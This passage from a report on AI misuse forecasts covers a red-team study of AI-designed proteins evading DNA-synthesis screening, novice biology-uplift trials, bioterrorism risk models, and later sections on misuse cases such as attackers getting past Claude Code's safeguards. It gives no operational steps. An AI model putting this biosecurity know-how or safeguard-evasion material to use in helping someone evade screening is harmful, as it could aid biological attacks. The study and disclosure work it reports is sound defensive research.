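None of the evidence about the three attacks suggests that a red team had found them in advance. A more recent case shows what a red team can do when it has a specific safeguard to test. Companies that make DNA to order use software to check orders for the genetic code of known dangerous proteins. Microsoft researchers wanted to know whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of these proteins that the software would miss.

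The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reported that researchers initially sent altered sequences to four DNA companies while preparing for a workshop in October 2023, and virtually all the potentially harmful ones passed the screening. A larger team, including people from DNA companies and developers of screening software, then set out to measure the problem and fix it. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the results in *Science* as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

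Thousands of altered versions of dangerous proteins had escaped detection. The team developed updated software, and companies began using it before any known misuse of this kind. According to *The Paraphrase Project*, the study's website, it can flag dangerous proteins even when someone has altered their sequences with design tools, though it misses some. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they do not know how many would have been harmful.

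The study is stronger evidence than either exercise because the researchers tried to defeat a real safeguard and could repeat the test after the repair. They did not examine who might attempt such an attack or how likely one was.

Like a list of invasive species, screening is also limited by what is known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre said that predicting harmful synthetic proteins that do not yet exist is a significant challenge.

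### Does publishing a weakness help attackers?

A red team that publishes a weakness may teach attackers about it. A 1999 memo by Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, is some evidence for this concern. He wrote that the group had become aware of biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make.

The mousepox experiment raised the same question. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* reports that the Australian government thought publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising the danger. This is a good argument about preventing accidents, but it is much less reassuring about someone who wants to create a dangerous virus.

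The DNA researchers took a better approach and told defenders first. The Tech reported that at the 2023 workshop they met Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the White House's National Security Council, who had read their draft and advised them not to distribute it. They worked privately with companies and biosecurity specialists on a fix. The *Science* paper appeared in October 2025, almost two years after their first technical report. Even then they held back the most sensitive material, which other researchers can request from a non-profit organisation that vets applicants.

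This approach, known as managed disclosure, works well when a repair exists and the people who need to install it are few and easy to reach. By the time the paper came out, an attacker who read it would have learned mainly about a weakness that many companies had already reduced. The paper may still help someone who finds a company with old software or no screening. Managed disclosure would have helped less in the mousepox case, because nobody had a quick repair to distribute before publication.

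Holding back technical details does not prevent the problem in al-Zawahiri's memo either, since general public warnings were enough to attract interest. Officials who want money for defences usually have to issue such warnings, as the organisers of Dark Winter did. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the red team's work, including how serious the weakness was and how well the repair works.

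## Did experts foresee what AI would add to biological misuse?

Experts have made two sets of forecasts about AI and biology whose outcomes are now known, and the two were wrong in opposite directions. AI matched a team of top virologists on a written test years earlier than most respondents expected, but it helped beginners in a real laboratory much less than the experts expected.

### The written test

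The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a 2025 survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Respondents estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028, and then how that chance would change in each of 13 scenarios about what AI could do. In one scenario, AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about experiments that have gone wrong.

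The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. Most respondents did not expect that to happen until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey and more than five years early. The experts were well qualified in biology (78% had a doctorate), but the question was mainly about how fast AI would improve.

The risk estimates are much harder to check than the date. As with the Lugar survey, only a very long period without an event could refute them. For a risk of 1.5% a year, that would take about 200 years.

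The estimates are also hard to reconcile. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, and at 1.5% if a model scored highly on a written test. The small difference could be noise, but making a virus is much closer to an attack than answering questions about one, so one would expect the first estimate to be much higher. The experts seem to have assumed that a model with such a high score would also be very useful in a laboratory.

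### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested that assumption in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Their organisation, the non-profit Active Site, recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to a group that could use AI models and the internet, and 76 to a group that could use only the internet.

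For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. Staff gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and use cells to produce the virus. The AI group had the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including o3. The developers' safety classifiers were off, so blocked requests are unlikely to explain the result. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

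Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

Thirty superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, gives their median forecasts. The differences in the last column were calculated for this report.

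| | Internet only | With AI | Gain from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points |

The superforecasters came closest, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the answers, the groups kept this order a little over 75% of the time, which is weak support for a ranking.

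The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how many novices would succeed with the internet alone, which they put at almost a third. Their median forecasts implied that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.3, which was closer to the actual ratio than the doubling implied by the superforecasters' medians. Even the trial's designers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it.

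Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and answered again. Their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues counted 26 forecasters who lowered their estimates, 30 who made no change and nine who raised theirs, although they write in their summary that most forecasters lowered their estimates slightly.

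Such a small change is defensible because the forecast covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, and beginners are only one possible source of either. The forecasters also thought that a much larger effect in the laboratory would raise the risk fairly modestly. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

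### What the result can rule out

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so a few more successes in either group would have changed the comparison a lot. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

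The median forecasts of 12% and 27% imply a ratio of 2.25, which is inside that interval. The trial is therefore consistent with the forecast that AI would roughly double a beginner's chances, but not with the forecast of a 15-point gain. By a standard method, the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the groups is from about 10 points worse with AI to about 7 points better. The AI group's success rate was probably between 1% and 13%, so even the superforecasters' 16% was too high.

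Hong and colleagues also calculated the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%, but only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling, which would have raised it to about 12%. It would therefore probably have missed a doubling, even though that rise of about six percentage points would mean nearly twice as many people could do the work.

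Other results suggest that AI helped a little. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The difference in success rates was just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and did better at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed this analysis after the trial, knowing that few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

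Unlike an attacker, participants in the trial did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process. But they had only eight weeks, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, limits an attacker would not face. Nobody knows whether the trial was easier or harder overall than an attacker's task.

### Why high scores did not bring more success

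AI helps beginners with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices using AI answered over 17% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for novices using only the internet. That is about 3.4 times the success rate. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. The exception was a test of long-form virology answers, where the AI group scored 53% and the internet group 58%.

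Part of the gap between AI's results on computer-based tests and its results in the laboratory comes from the users. Experts write the questions in most biology tests, using the right technical terms. A beginner may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of sick cells might have helped a model find the problem. People who used AI more did no better in the cell task than people who used it less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading.

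The models were also often wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original data suggested that 56 people had chosen the right pieces of DNA, but many of them had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used the right pieces and the right method. Since 12 people assembled the pieces successfully, the success rate for the practical step could have been as high as 41%. The original data had put it at 21%, which made the practical work seem to be most of the difficulty.

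That figure may be too high for beginners in general, because those who chose correctly may also have been more capable. The reanalysis still weakens the most reassuring reading of the trial, that beginners will fail for lack of practical skill however good the advice is. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

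Researchers disagree about how far the need for practical skill will keep protecting the public. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that the simplest routes to biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The cell task partly supports this, since more than half of the novices managed it without AI, although it was supposed to depend on skills learned from a mentor. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks.

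### Newer models

The trial tested models that are now well over a year old. Luca Righetti, one of its co-authors, wrote for the evaluation group METR (2026) that developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, while companies usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

More recent work suggests that AI has become more useful for planning, but offers less evidence about practical work. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone. The institute also reported that novices using AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. This is concerning, but it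 doesn't show how much AI helped, because some novices succeed without it.

In November 2026 the developer Reflection published a small trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Twenty people had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, ten using Reflection's new Beam model and ten using Kimi K3, a rival model that was already available. Comparing the two groups can show whether Beam would add to the risk from Kimi K3. Because no group worked without AI, the trial can't show how much either model helps beyond what people could do with the internet alone. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, and Reflection says its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

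OpenAI has also moved its tests closer to laboratory conditions. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which the model did laboratory work on harmless organisms in a simulation. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks that use raw experimental data, because the tidy charts in older tests may leave out the ambiguity of real results. Both test the model working alone, so they don't measure what a beginner can do with its help.

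As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of 2026 models on the scale of Active Site's. Its null result still stands for mid-2025 models but is weak evidence about current ones. After seeing that result, the forecasters predicted that if the trial were repeated, 7% of the group using AI would succeed in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts may well be too low, because they assume slow progress, as the forecasts about the virology test did, and the models have since stopped making some of the mistakes that held participants back.

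### From a test result to a risk estimate

Even if a new trial did find a large effect, a developer would still need to know how much more likely an attack had become. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organisation Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), presents a simple model for estimating this. The model covers one kind of attack, in which a lone person or very small group engineers a virus to start an epidemic.

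Righetti divides potential attackers into three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM), and 200 million others. For each group, the model multiplies:

- the number of people;
- the share who could make the virus in a laboratory;
- the share whom nobody would catch or stop;
- the share who would try in a given year.

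Righetti adds up the three groups to get the expected number of attacks a year that reach a release. This is then multiplied by a 20% chance that a release grows into an epidemic, and by the number of deaths such an epidemic might cause (central estimate 2.5 million).

The AI scenario has two conditions. A randomised trial must show that AI raises the share of STEM graduates able to make influenza virus by 10 percentage points, from about 1% to 11%, and a panel of experts must judge that AI helps people write satisfactory attack plans. The table gives central estimates, with 90% intervals in brackets.

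| | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People who could engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.87 million) |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,000–305,000) |

(Righetti's published inputs are rounded and do not multiply exactly to these totals.) The expected deaths are an average over many possible years. In almost every year nobody would die, and in a very rare year millions might. Righetti values the extra 12,000 expected deaths at about $100 billion a year, enough to count as severe harm under OpenAI's policy.

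The number of capable people rises 11-fold but the risk rises only sevenfold, because most of the newly capable people do not have doctorates in biology and Righetti assumes that such people are much less likely to try. Righetti estimates that STEM graduates make 0.03 attempts per million people a year at baseline, compared with 0.3 per million for the biologists. With AI, the rate for STEM graduates doubles to 0.06, because Righetti assumes that more people will try if the task is easier.

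Laboratory trials can't measure these rates, and attacks of this kind are too rare to estimate them from. The model multiplies its factors, so an error in one changes the result by the same proportion. If people in all three groups were ten times as likely to try, the risk would be ten times as high. The earlier bioterrorism forecasts had the same weakness, since the forecasters knew more about pathogens than about the people who might use them. But the guess is explicit in this model, so a critic can replace it and see how the result changes.

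The sevenfold increase is probably more reliable than either percentage. An error in the estimated chance that an outbreak spreads, for example, changes both percentages by the same factor and cancels out in the ratio. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model and gave their own estimates, with medians of 0.1% at baseline and 0.6% with AI. But they had Righetti's report when they made these estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

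Active Site's results bear on the first condition. The confidence interval for the difference between the groups ends at a gain of about 7 points, so mid-2025 AI systems probably fell short of the required 10. The comparison is loose because most participants had not yet graduated and worked on separate tasks with a harmless virus. The trial did not address attack plans. A developer who used the model today would have to guess both the laboratory result for a current AI system and how many people would try to misuse it.

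Righetti's scenario also leaves out attacks by states and attacks with anthrax. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure uplift separately for different kinds of user. Organised groups can pool their skills and equipment, while insiders can get round the checks that stop others. States may gain less in relative terms because they can already do so much, but even a modest improvement for them could matter more. A trial of beginners would have shown little about how much AI could help an insider such as the army scientist who probably sent the anthrax letters.

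## How did the first forecasts of AI misuse turn out?

Forecasts about AI misuse in general are older than those about AI and biology, so they have had longer to come true. The best-known early forecast began with a February 2017 workshop in Oxford of specialists in AI, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism, and 26 authors published it a year later.

### The 2018 scenarios

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) described 19 ways people might use AI to cause harm. They considered only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, meaning by February 2023. They cautioned that the scenarios were not "definitive forecasts" and that some might never happen. But they also said they focused on attacks that were likely to happen soon if defences did not improve, so it is fair to ask how many of them happened.

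The table scores 11 of the 19. It leaves out several that outsiders could hardly observe, such as criminals using AI to pick victims by their wealth.

| Scenario (February 2018, for the period to February 2023) | How specific it was | What happened by late 2026 | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailored messages and chatbots that impersonate a victim's contacts, perhaps eventually on video | Detailed method, no scale | Spread after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022; in early 2024 a fake video call cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million | About a year late |
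| AI that finds software flaws and writes attacks | Detailed story of a worldwide ransomware outbreak | Claude Mythos Preview did both in tests in 2026; no publicly known outbreak resembles the story | Not as described |
| AI that helps hackers choose targets and avoid detection | Vague about how much AI would do | Anthropic reported in November 2025 that state-backed hackers had used Claude for most of a spying campaign | Nearly three years late |
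| AI that talks to ransomware victims | Named the task | Security researchers found a ransomware group offering this in 2025 | About two years late |
| Crowds of human-like software agents that overwhelm a website | Named the method | No major case publicly known | Not as described |
| Terrorists using driverless vehicles or robots as bombs | Detailed story of a cleaning robot that kills a minister | Drone bombs became common in war, mostly with human pilots; no known attack by a driverless car or cleaning robot | Not as described |
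| Self-aiming rifles that give unskilled people a sniper's ability | Named the weapon and the user | No known case; Israel reportedly killed an Iranian scientist in 2020 with an AI-assisted, remote-controlled gun | Not as described |
| Coordinated attacks by drone swarms | Named the method, no actor | Israel's army reportedly used a swarm in Gaza in 2021 | On time |
| Governments automating surveillance to suppress dissent | Broad | China was already doing this in Xinjiang | On time, but already under way |
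| Highly realistic fake videos of state leaders | Named the method and the target | In March 2022 a crude fake showed Ukraine's president telling troops to surrender | On time, but unconvincing |
| Personalised disinformation aimed at voters in swing districts | Named the target and the aim | No large campaign of this kind confirmed | Not as described |

By this count, three of the 11 scenarios occurred within five years, three more occurred later, and five have not occurred as described. The hit rate was 27% at the five-year deadline and 55% by late 2026.

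These scores depend heavily on judgement. A strict scorer would reject the Ukrainian video because it fooled few people, lowering the hit rate at the deadline to 18% (2 of 11). A lenient scorer would count anything of the same general kind by late 2026, including the Iranian killing and Mythos Preview's tests, giving a hit rate of 82% (9 of 11). Choosing different scenarios from the 19 would also change the figures.

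The physical scenarios were the least accurate. Brundage and colleagues had noted that much of robotics was improving more slowly than other areas of AI, but several of their scenarios still required capable, cheap robots. They also worried most about small groups and lone attackers, whereas a state with a large military budget was reportedly behind the swarm and the remote-controlled gun.

Brundage and colleagues predicted how AI would change digital attacks better than they predicted when. Criminals used to choose between sending millions of crude messages and spending hours researching one victim. Their report argued that AI would remove much of this trade-off, and that an attacker might no longer need to speak the victim's language. There was some evidence for this, since researchers had already built a system that wrote tailored tweets and persuaded many people to click on a link. Routine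 criminal use took more than five years to follow, because criminals needed a model that was cheap, fluent and easy to use.

Some of these forecasts are hard to check. The same report quotes a 2017 survey of people at Black Hat, a computer security conference, in which 62% expected attackers to use AI within 12 months. Nobody can say whether they were right because, as Brundage and colleagues pointed out, an email written by AI leaves much the same traces as one written by a person or a simple program.

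Brundage and colleagues gave little attention to a misuse that had already begun. In late 2017, Reddit users started using face-swapping software to put real people's faces into pornographic videos. The report mentions this in one paragraph, as an early sign that people might stop trusting video evidence, and credits websites with slowing its spread. It treats the misuse as a warning about politics, although the people in the videos were already being harmed, and none of its 19 scenarios covers it. In 2019, the company Deeptrace found that 96% of the deepfakes it could locate online were pornographic.

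### GPT-2: a false alarm or an early warning?

Three authors of the 2018 report, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, soon helped to make a real decision about a release. In February 2019 they were among the authors of OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), which announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. The announcement listed four likely misuses:

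- writing misleading news articles;
- impersonating people online;
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media;
- automating spam and phishing.

OpenAI gave no dates or probabilities for the misuse it forecast. It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion parameters (a measure of size), and published a version less than a tenth that size. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model in November.

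OpenAI used the nine months to look for misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes how staff monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, but these people showed little technical skill, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. The researchers concluded that the discussion was mostly a reaction to press coverage.

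When it released the full model, OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no code for doing so and no actual cases. In a survey by researchers at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the version already public.

The monitoring was weakest for state-backed groups, which do not plan operations on public forums. OpenAI considered these groups the greatest danger, and Solaiman and colleagues judged them the most likely to have both the means and the motive to misuse GPT-2. The lack of evidence of misuse is therefore a fairly good sign that amateurs did not misuse the model, but it is a poor guide to what governments did, and several had experimented with it.

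OpenAI may have raised a false alarm. Oren Etzioni, who ran a research institute that had also released a language model in stages, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the careful process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". The delay does not explain why so little misuse occurred, because students at Brown University published a similar model that spammers could have used before OpenAI released its own largest version. No major campaign using GPT-2 came to light after that release either.

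The other reading is that OpenAI was right but several years too early. All four misuses appeared with stronger models. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI said it had shut down five covert influence operations, including ones from Russia, China and Iran, that had used its models to write articles and social media posts. By then criminals were also using chatbots to write phishing messages and impersonate people. OpenAI did not invent this defence later, since it had written in August 2019 that the issues with large models would grow over time.

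Solaiman and colleagues identified two obstacles to misuse. GPT-2 could not reliably produce convincing messages without a person checking them, and using it took some programming. They expected that someone would eventually build a public service for generating text at scale, which would let unskilled people misuse language models, but said it was hard to predict when. OpenAI itself began offering such a service in 2020 and launched ChatGPT in November 2022.

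Forecasts of the scale of misuse were less accurate. Supporters of the delay emphasised how much text these models could produce. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that fake media had never been so easy to make. In a piece for Brookings, researchers warned that GPT-2 could greatly increase the volume of online noise. They had found that readers often noticed errors in AI-written stories but believed them anyway. Text did become easy to produce, but OpenAI said that none of the five operations it shut down in 2024 had gained a large audience.

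Both readings are partly right because they are about different forecasts. The forecast that people would misuse GPT-2 itself was a false alarm, though they did misuse models like it, as the broader forecast said. The first forecast is the one that matters for a release decision. The second had no deadline, so it could never have been proved wrong, and it would have justified withholding almost any language model. Still, the delay did little harm, and it gave researchers time to study how to detect AI-written text. Clark defended the delay to MIT Technology Review as a way to create an example for later, more serious decisions.

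### The 2020 ranking of AI crimes

Caldwell, Andrews and colleagues (2020) tried to rank threats. In *AI-enabled future crime*, they listed 20 crimes that AI might make possible or easier. They took their examples from academic papers, the news and popular culture, according to ZDNet's *Evil AI*, and then asked a few dozen experts to assess them at a two-day seminar. The experts came from universities, companies, the police, government and the security agencies (Greatrix, 2020, *AI enabled future crime*).

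The University College London press release *'Deepfakes' ranked as most serious AI crime threat* (2020) lists the four criteria for the ranking: how much harm a crime could do, how much money it could make, how easy it would be to carry out and how hard it would be to stop. Fake audio and video ranked first. The other crimes of high concern were driverless vehicles used as weapons, tailored phishing, disruption of AI-controlled systems, large-scale blackmail and AI-written fake news.

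The forecast covers 15 years, until about 2035. Nobody is publicly known to have used a driverless vehicle as a weapon, but it is too early to call that warning a false alarm. Like the British species scores, the ranking reflected how much harm a threat could do as well as how likely it was.

Ranking impersonation first looks right so far. The researchers described criminals discrediting public figures and posing as someone's child on a video call to ask for money, and both kinds of deception have since become familiar. The forecast was not difficult, though, because criminals had already used a copy of a chief executive's voice to take €220,000 from a British energy company in 2019, before the ranking appeared. An earlier record like this was also one of the best signs that an invasive species would arrive.

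Official fraud figures give less support to the idea that AI impersonation has become the dominant crime. The table compares losses reported to two US agencies in the year of the ranking and four years later. "Business email compromise" means posing as a boss or supplier to get a company to send money.

| Reported losses in the United States | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission: all fraud | $3.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
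| Of which impersonation scams | $1.2 billion (36%) | $2.95 billion (24%) |
| FBI: all internet crime | $4.2 billion | $16.6 billion |
| Of which business email compromise | $1.8 billion (43%) | $2.8 billion (17%) |

Losses from impersonation more than doubled in the first set of figures and rose by about half in the second. But losses from other kinds of fraud grew faster in both, so impersonation's share of the total fell. If cheap voice and video copying had transformed fraud by 2024, that share would probably have risen.

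This is weak evidence because the totals do not separate crimes that used AI from those that did not. Criminals also use fake celebrity videos to promote bogus investments, and the Federal Trade Commission counts these as investment scams. Some victims never learn that the voice was fake, and many never report the crime. The figures are consistent with AI playing a small part in most fraud or a large part in a few kinds. They do show that an expert panel can correctly identify a growing crime without predicting its share of the total.

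The list also had a gap similar to the one in the 2018 report. None of its 20 headings mentions sexual images made without consent, although making them was already the main use of deepfakes. The panel scored crimes partly by their profits, which tends to give less weight to crimes that people commit for other reasons.

### Deepfakes and elections

Warnings about fake videos in politics became much more common before 2024, when countries with about half the world's population held elections. In January 2024 the World Economic Forum published a survey of nearly 1,500 experts, who ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years. The accompanying report linked this risk to AI and the coming elections.

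Some of what the forecasters feared happened. In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call that used an AI copy of President Biden's voice to urge them not to vote in the state's primary. An American political consultant, rather than a foreign government, was behind it.

AI misuse had much smaller effects on the 2024 elections than many people had expected. PolitiFact concluded that AI did not play an outsized role in spreading false information in the US election, and that people trying to mislead voters still relied mainly on older methods, such as real images with false captions. Researchers at Britain's Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-made disinformation or deepfakes in the UK general election and no evidence that they had changed the result. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation about elections, politics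 and social issues that its fact-checkers identified during major elections.

These studies cover only the fakes that people noticed, and a small effect on voters is difficult to detect in any election. The studies are strong evidence against the prediction that fakes would overwhelm an election, but weaker evidence against subtler harm, such as people trusting genuine recordings less.

Two years later, AI was everywhere in American campaigns. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, found less than $50,000 of spending on AI-made ads in 2024. The later counts rose quickly:

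| Count published in 2026 | Spending on AI-made ads in the midterms |
|---|---|
| Early October | About $80 million, on almost 170 ads |
| October 21 (ads to October 11) | More than $137 million, on 220 videos |
| November 12 | $187 million |

Estimates of spending on AI-generated political ads include $80 million (Ridout and Franz, 2026, *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*), $137 million (Rogelberg, 2026, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*) and $187 million (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Deck puts the increase since 2024 at more than 3,000 times. Groups affiliated with the Republican Party were behind about 90% of the ads.

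The 3,000-fold increase started from almost zero, so it does not show that the disaster forecasters had predicted arrived two years late. The figure also covers only paid advertising, which excludes the fake Biden call. Total spending on ads had already approached $2 billion by late May, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, so AI-made ads made up well under a tenth of the total by November.

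More importantly, not all spending on AI-made ads pays for deception or other misuse. Rogelberg notes that some campaigns used AI only to replace stock footage, such as a shot of a handshake. The Texas Tribune (2026) described a parody that shows President Trump as a baby and carries YouTube's label for altered content.

An ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the US Senate in Texas, is at the other end. It shows an AI-made version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and giving a speech about God and gender that he never gave. Some cases lie in between, such as clips in which Talarico seems to read out his own social media posts. PolitiFact found that he had written the posts, but the clips of him reading them were fake.

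More than 70% of the 220 videos did not disclose their use of AI, but that doesn't show how many misled anyone. The Texas senator John Cornyn posted an unlabelled AI video depicting his rival Wesley Hunt as a "show dog", which probably few viewers mistook for real footage. A labelled fake can still do damage if people remember the words and forget the label. Travis Ridout, who helps run the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that false claims may influence even voters who recognise an ad as AI-made.

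The rules were also unclear. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reported that some campaigns voluntarily disclosed their use of AI and that states had a patchwork of laws. OPB (2026) reported that Oregon officials were investigating whether a congressional candidate had broken a two-year-old disclosure law.

Nobody has yet published a reliable estimate of how many votes these ads changed, or of how much of the $187 million was spent on deception. The total probably misses some AI use, because researchers find obvious fakes more easily than subtle editing. The ads may have hurt the candidates who paid for them, since FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire.

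The two-year delay had less to do with technology than with people's willingness to use it. Campaigns held back in 2024 because they feared a bad reaction from voters and the press, according to a study cited by PolitiFact. Ridout thinks Republicans used AI first because their leaders had spoken in favor of it and their voters were less likely to object. Forecasters who tracked only how realistic the videos were becoming would have missed this reluctance. The 2018 scenarios also imagined secret messages tailored to individual voters, but the best-documented fakes of 2026 were ordinary attack ads that candidates published under their own names.

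### What the forecasters got right

| Forecast | Date and period | Kind of misuse | Timing | Scale | Actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 scenarios | February 2018, five years | Mostly right for digital attacks, mostly wrong for physical ones | Often one to three years late | Rarely stated | States did more, and lone attackers less, than feared |
| GPT-2 warning | February 2019, no period | Right | About four years early | Far too high for GPT-2 itself | Not specified |
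| Ranking of AI crimes | August 2020, 15 years | Right about impersonation, others undecided | Impersonation had already begun | Not stated | Right (criminals) |
| Election deepfakes | Early 2024, up to two years | Right | About two years early for US campaigns | Too high for 2024 | Mostly candidates' own campaigns by 2026 |

The forecasters were best at predicting the kind of misuse, and in most of the cases they got right, someone had already demonstrated it or tried it on a small scale. They were worse at timing. Some misuses came roughly one to four years later than forecast, an error that matters much more to a developer deciding whether to release a model this month than to a government planning new laws. The forecasters rarely predicted scale, and when they did, they usually overestimated the early effects. The hardest thing to predict was who would carry out the misuse, as it had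 been with the anthrax letters.

Another scorer could reasonably fill in several of these cells differently. Broad forecasts are especially easy to score generously, because scorers who know what happened will read the outcome into the original words. A fairer test would have several people score the forecasts independently against the same evidence, and would report how often they disagreed. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the four.

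## Were the major misuses since 2022 foreseen at release?

In most of the best-known cases of AI misuse since 2022, the developer had named that kind of misuse beforehand in a policy, licence or test report. Some developers did little more than forbid it, while others built protections that people got past.

The six cases below each involve an AI tool that people outside the developer could first use in or after August 2022. Each appears in an incident database or in a report by a developer or security company, and each drew wide news coverage. Other misuses meet the same conditions, so the selection still involves judgement. Each case gets one of four codes:

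- unnamed: the developer had published nothing about that kind of misuse;
- named but underestimated: the misuse came sooner, or on a larger scale, than the developer expected;
- named, safeguards failed: the developer had built protections, and people got past them;
- named, largely unaddressed: little more than a rule stood in the way.

| Misuse | What the developer had published | Code |
|---|---|---|
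| Sexual images made with Stable Diffusion, from August 2022 | Model card and licence, August 2022 | Named, largely unaddressed |
| Celebrity voices copied with ElevenLabs, January 2023 | Press release, January 23, 2023 | Not coded |
| Data theft and extortion with Claude Code, reported August 2025 | System card, May 2025 | Named, safeguards failed |
| State-linked spying with Claude Code, reported November 2025 | System card, May 2025; threat report, August 2025 | Named but underestimated |
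| Sexualised images made with Grok, December 2025 to January 2026 | Acceptable use policy, January 2025 | Named, largely unaddressed |
| Break-ins at more than 100 companies' websites, September to October 2026 | Anthropic's espionage report, November 2025, and its Project Glasswing announcement, April 2026 | Named, safeguards failed (Anthropic); not coded (DeepSeek) |

### Sexual images

On August 22, 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, a model that makes images from written descriptions, for anyone to download. ActuIA reported that the model had leaked before then and that users of the forum 4chan were already making naked images with it. Four days before the release, ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) described an ethical controversy over fake images of public figures and noted that Stable Diffusion lacked the filters OpenAI had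 put on a similar model.

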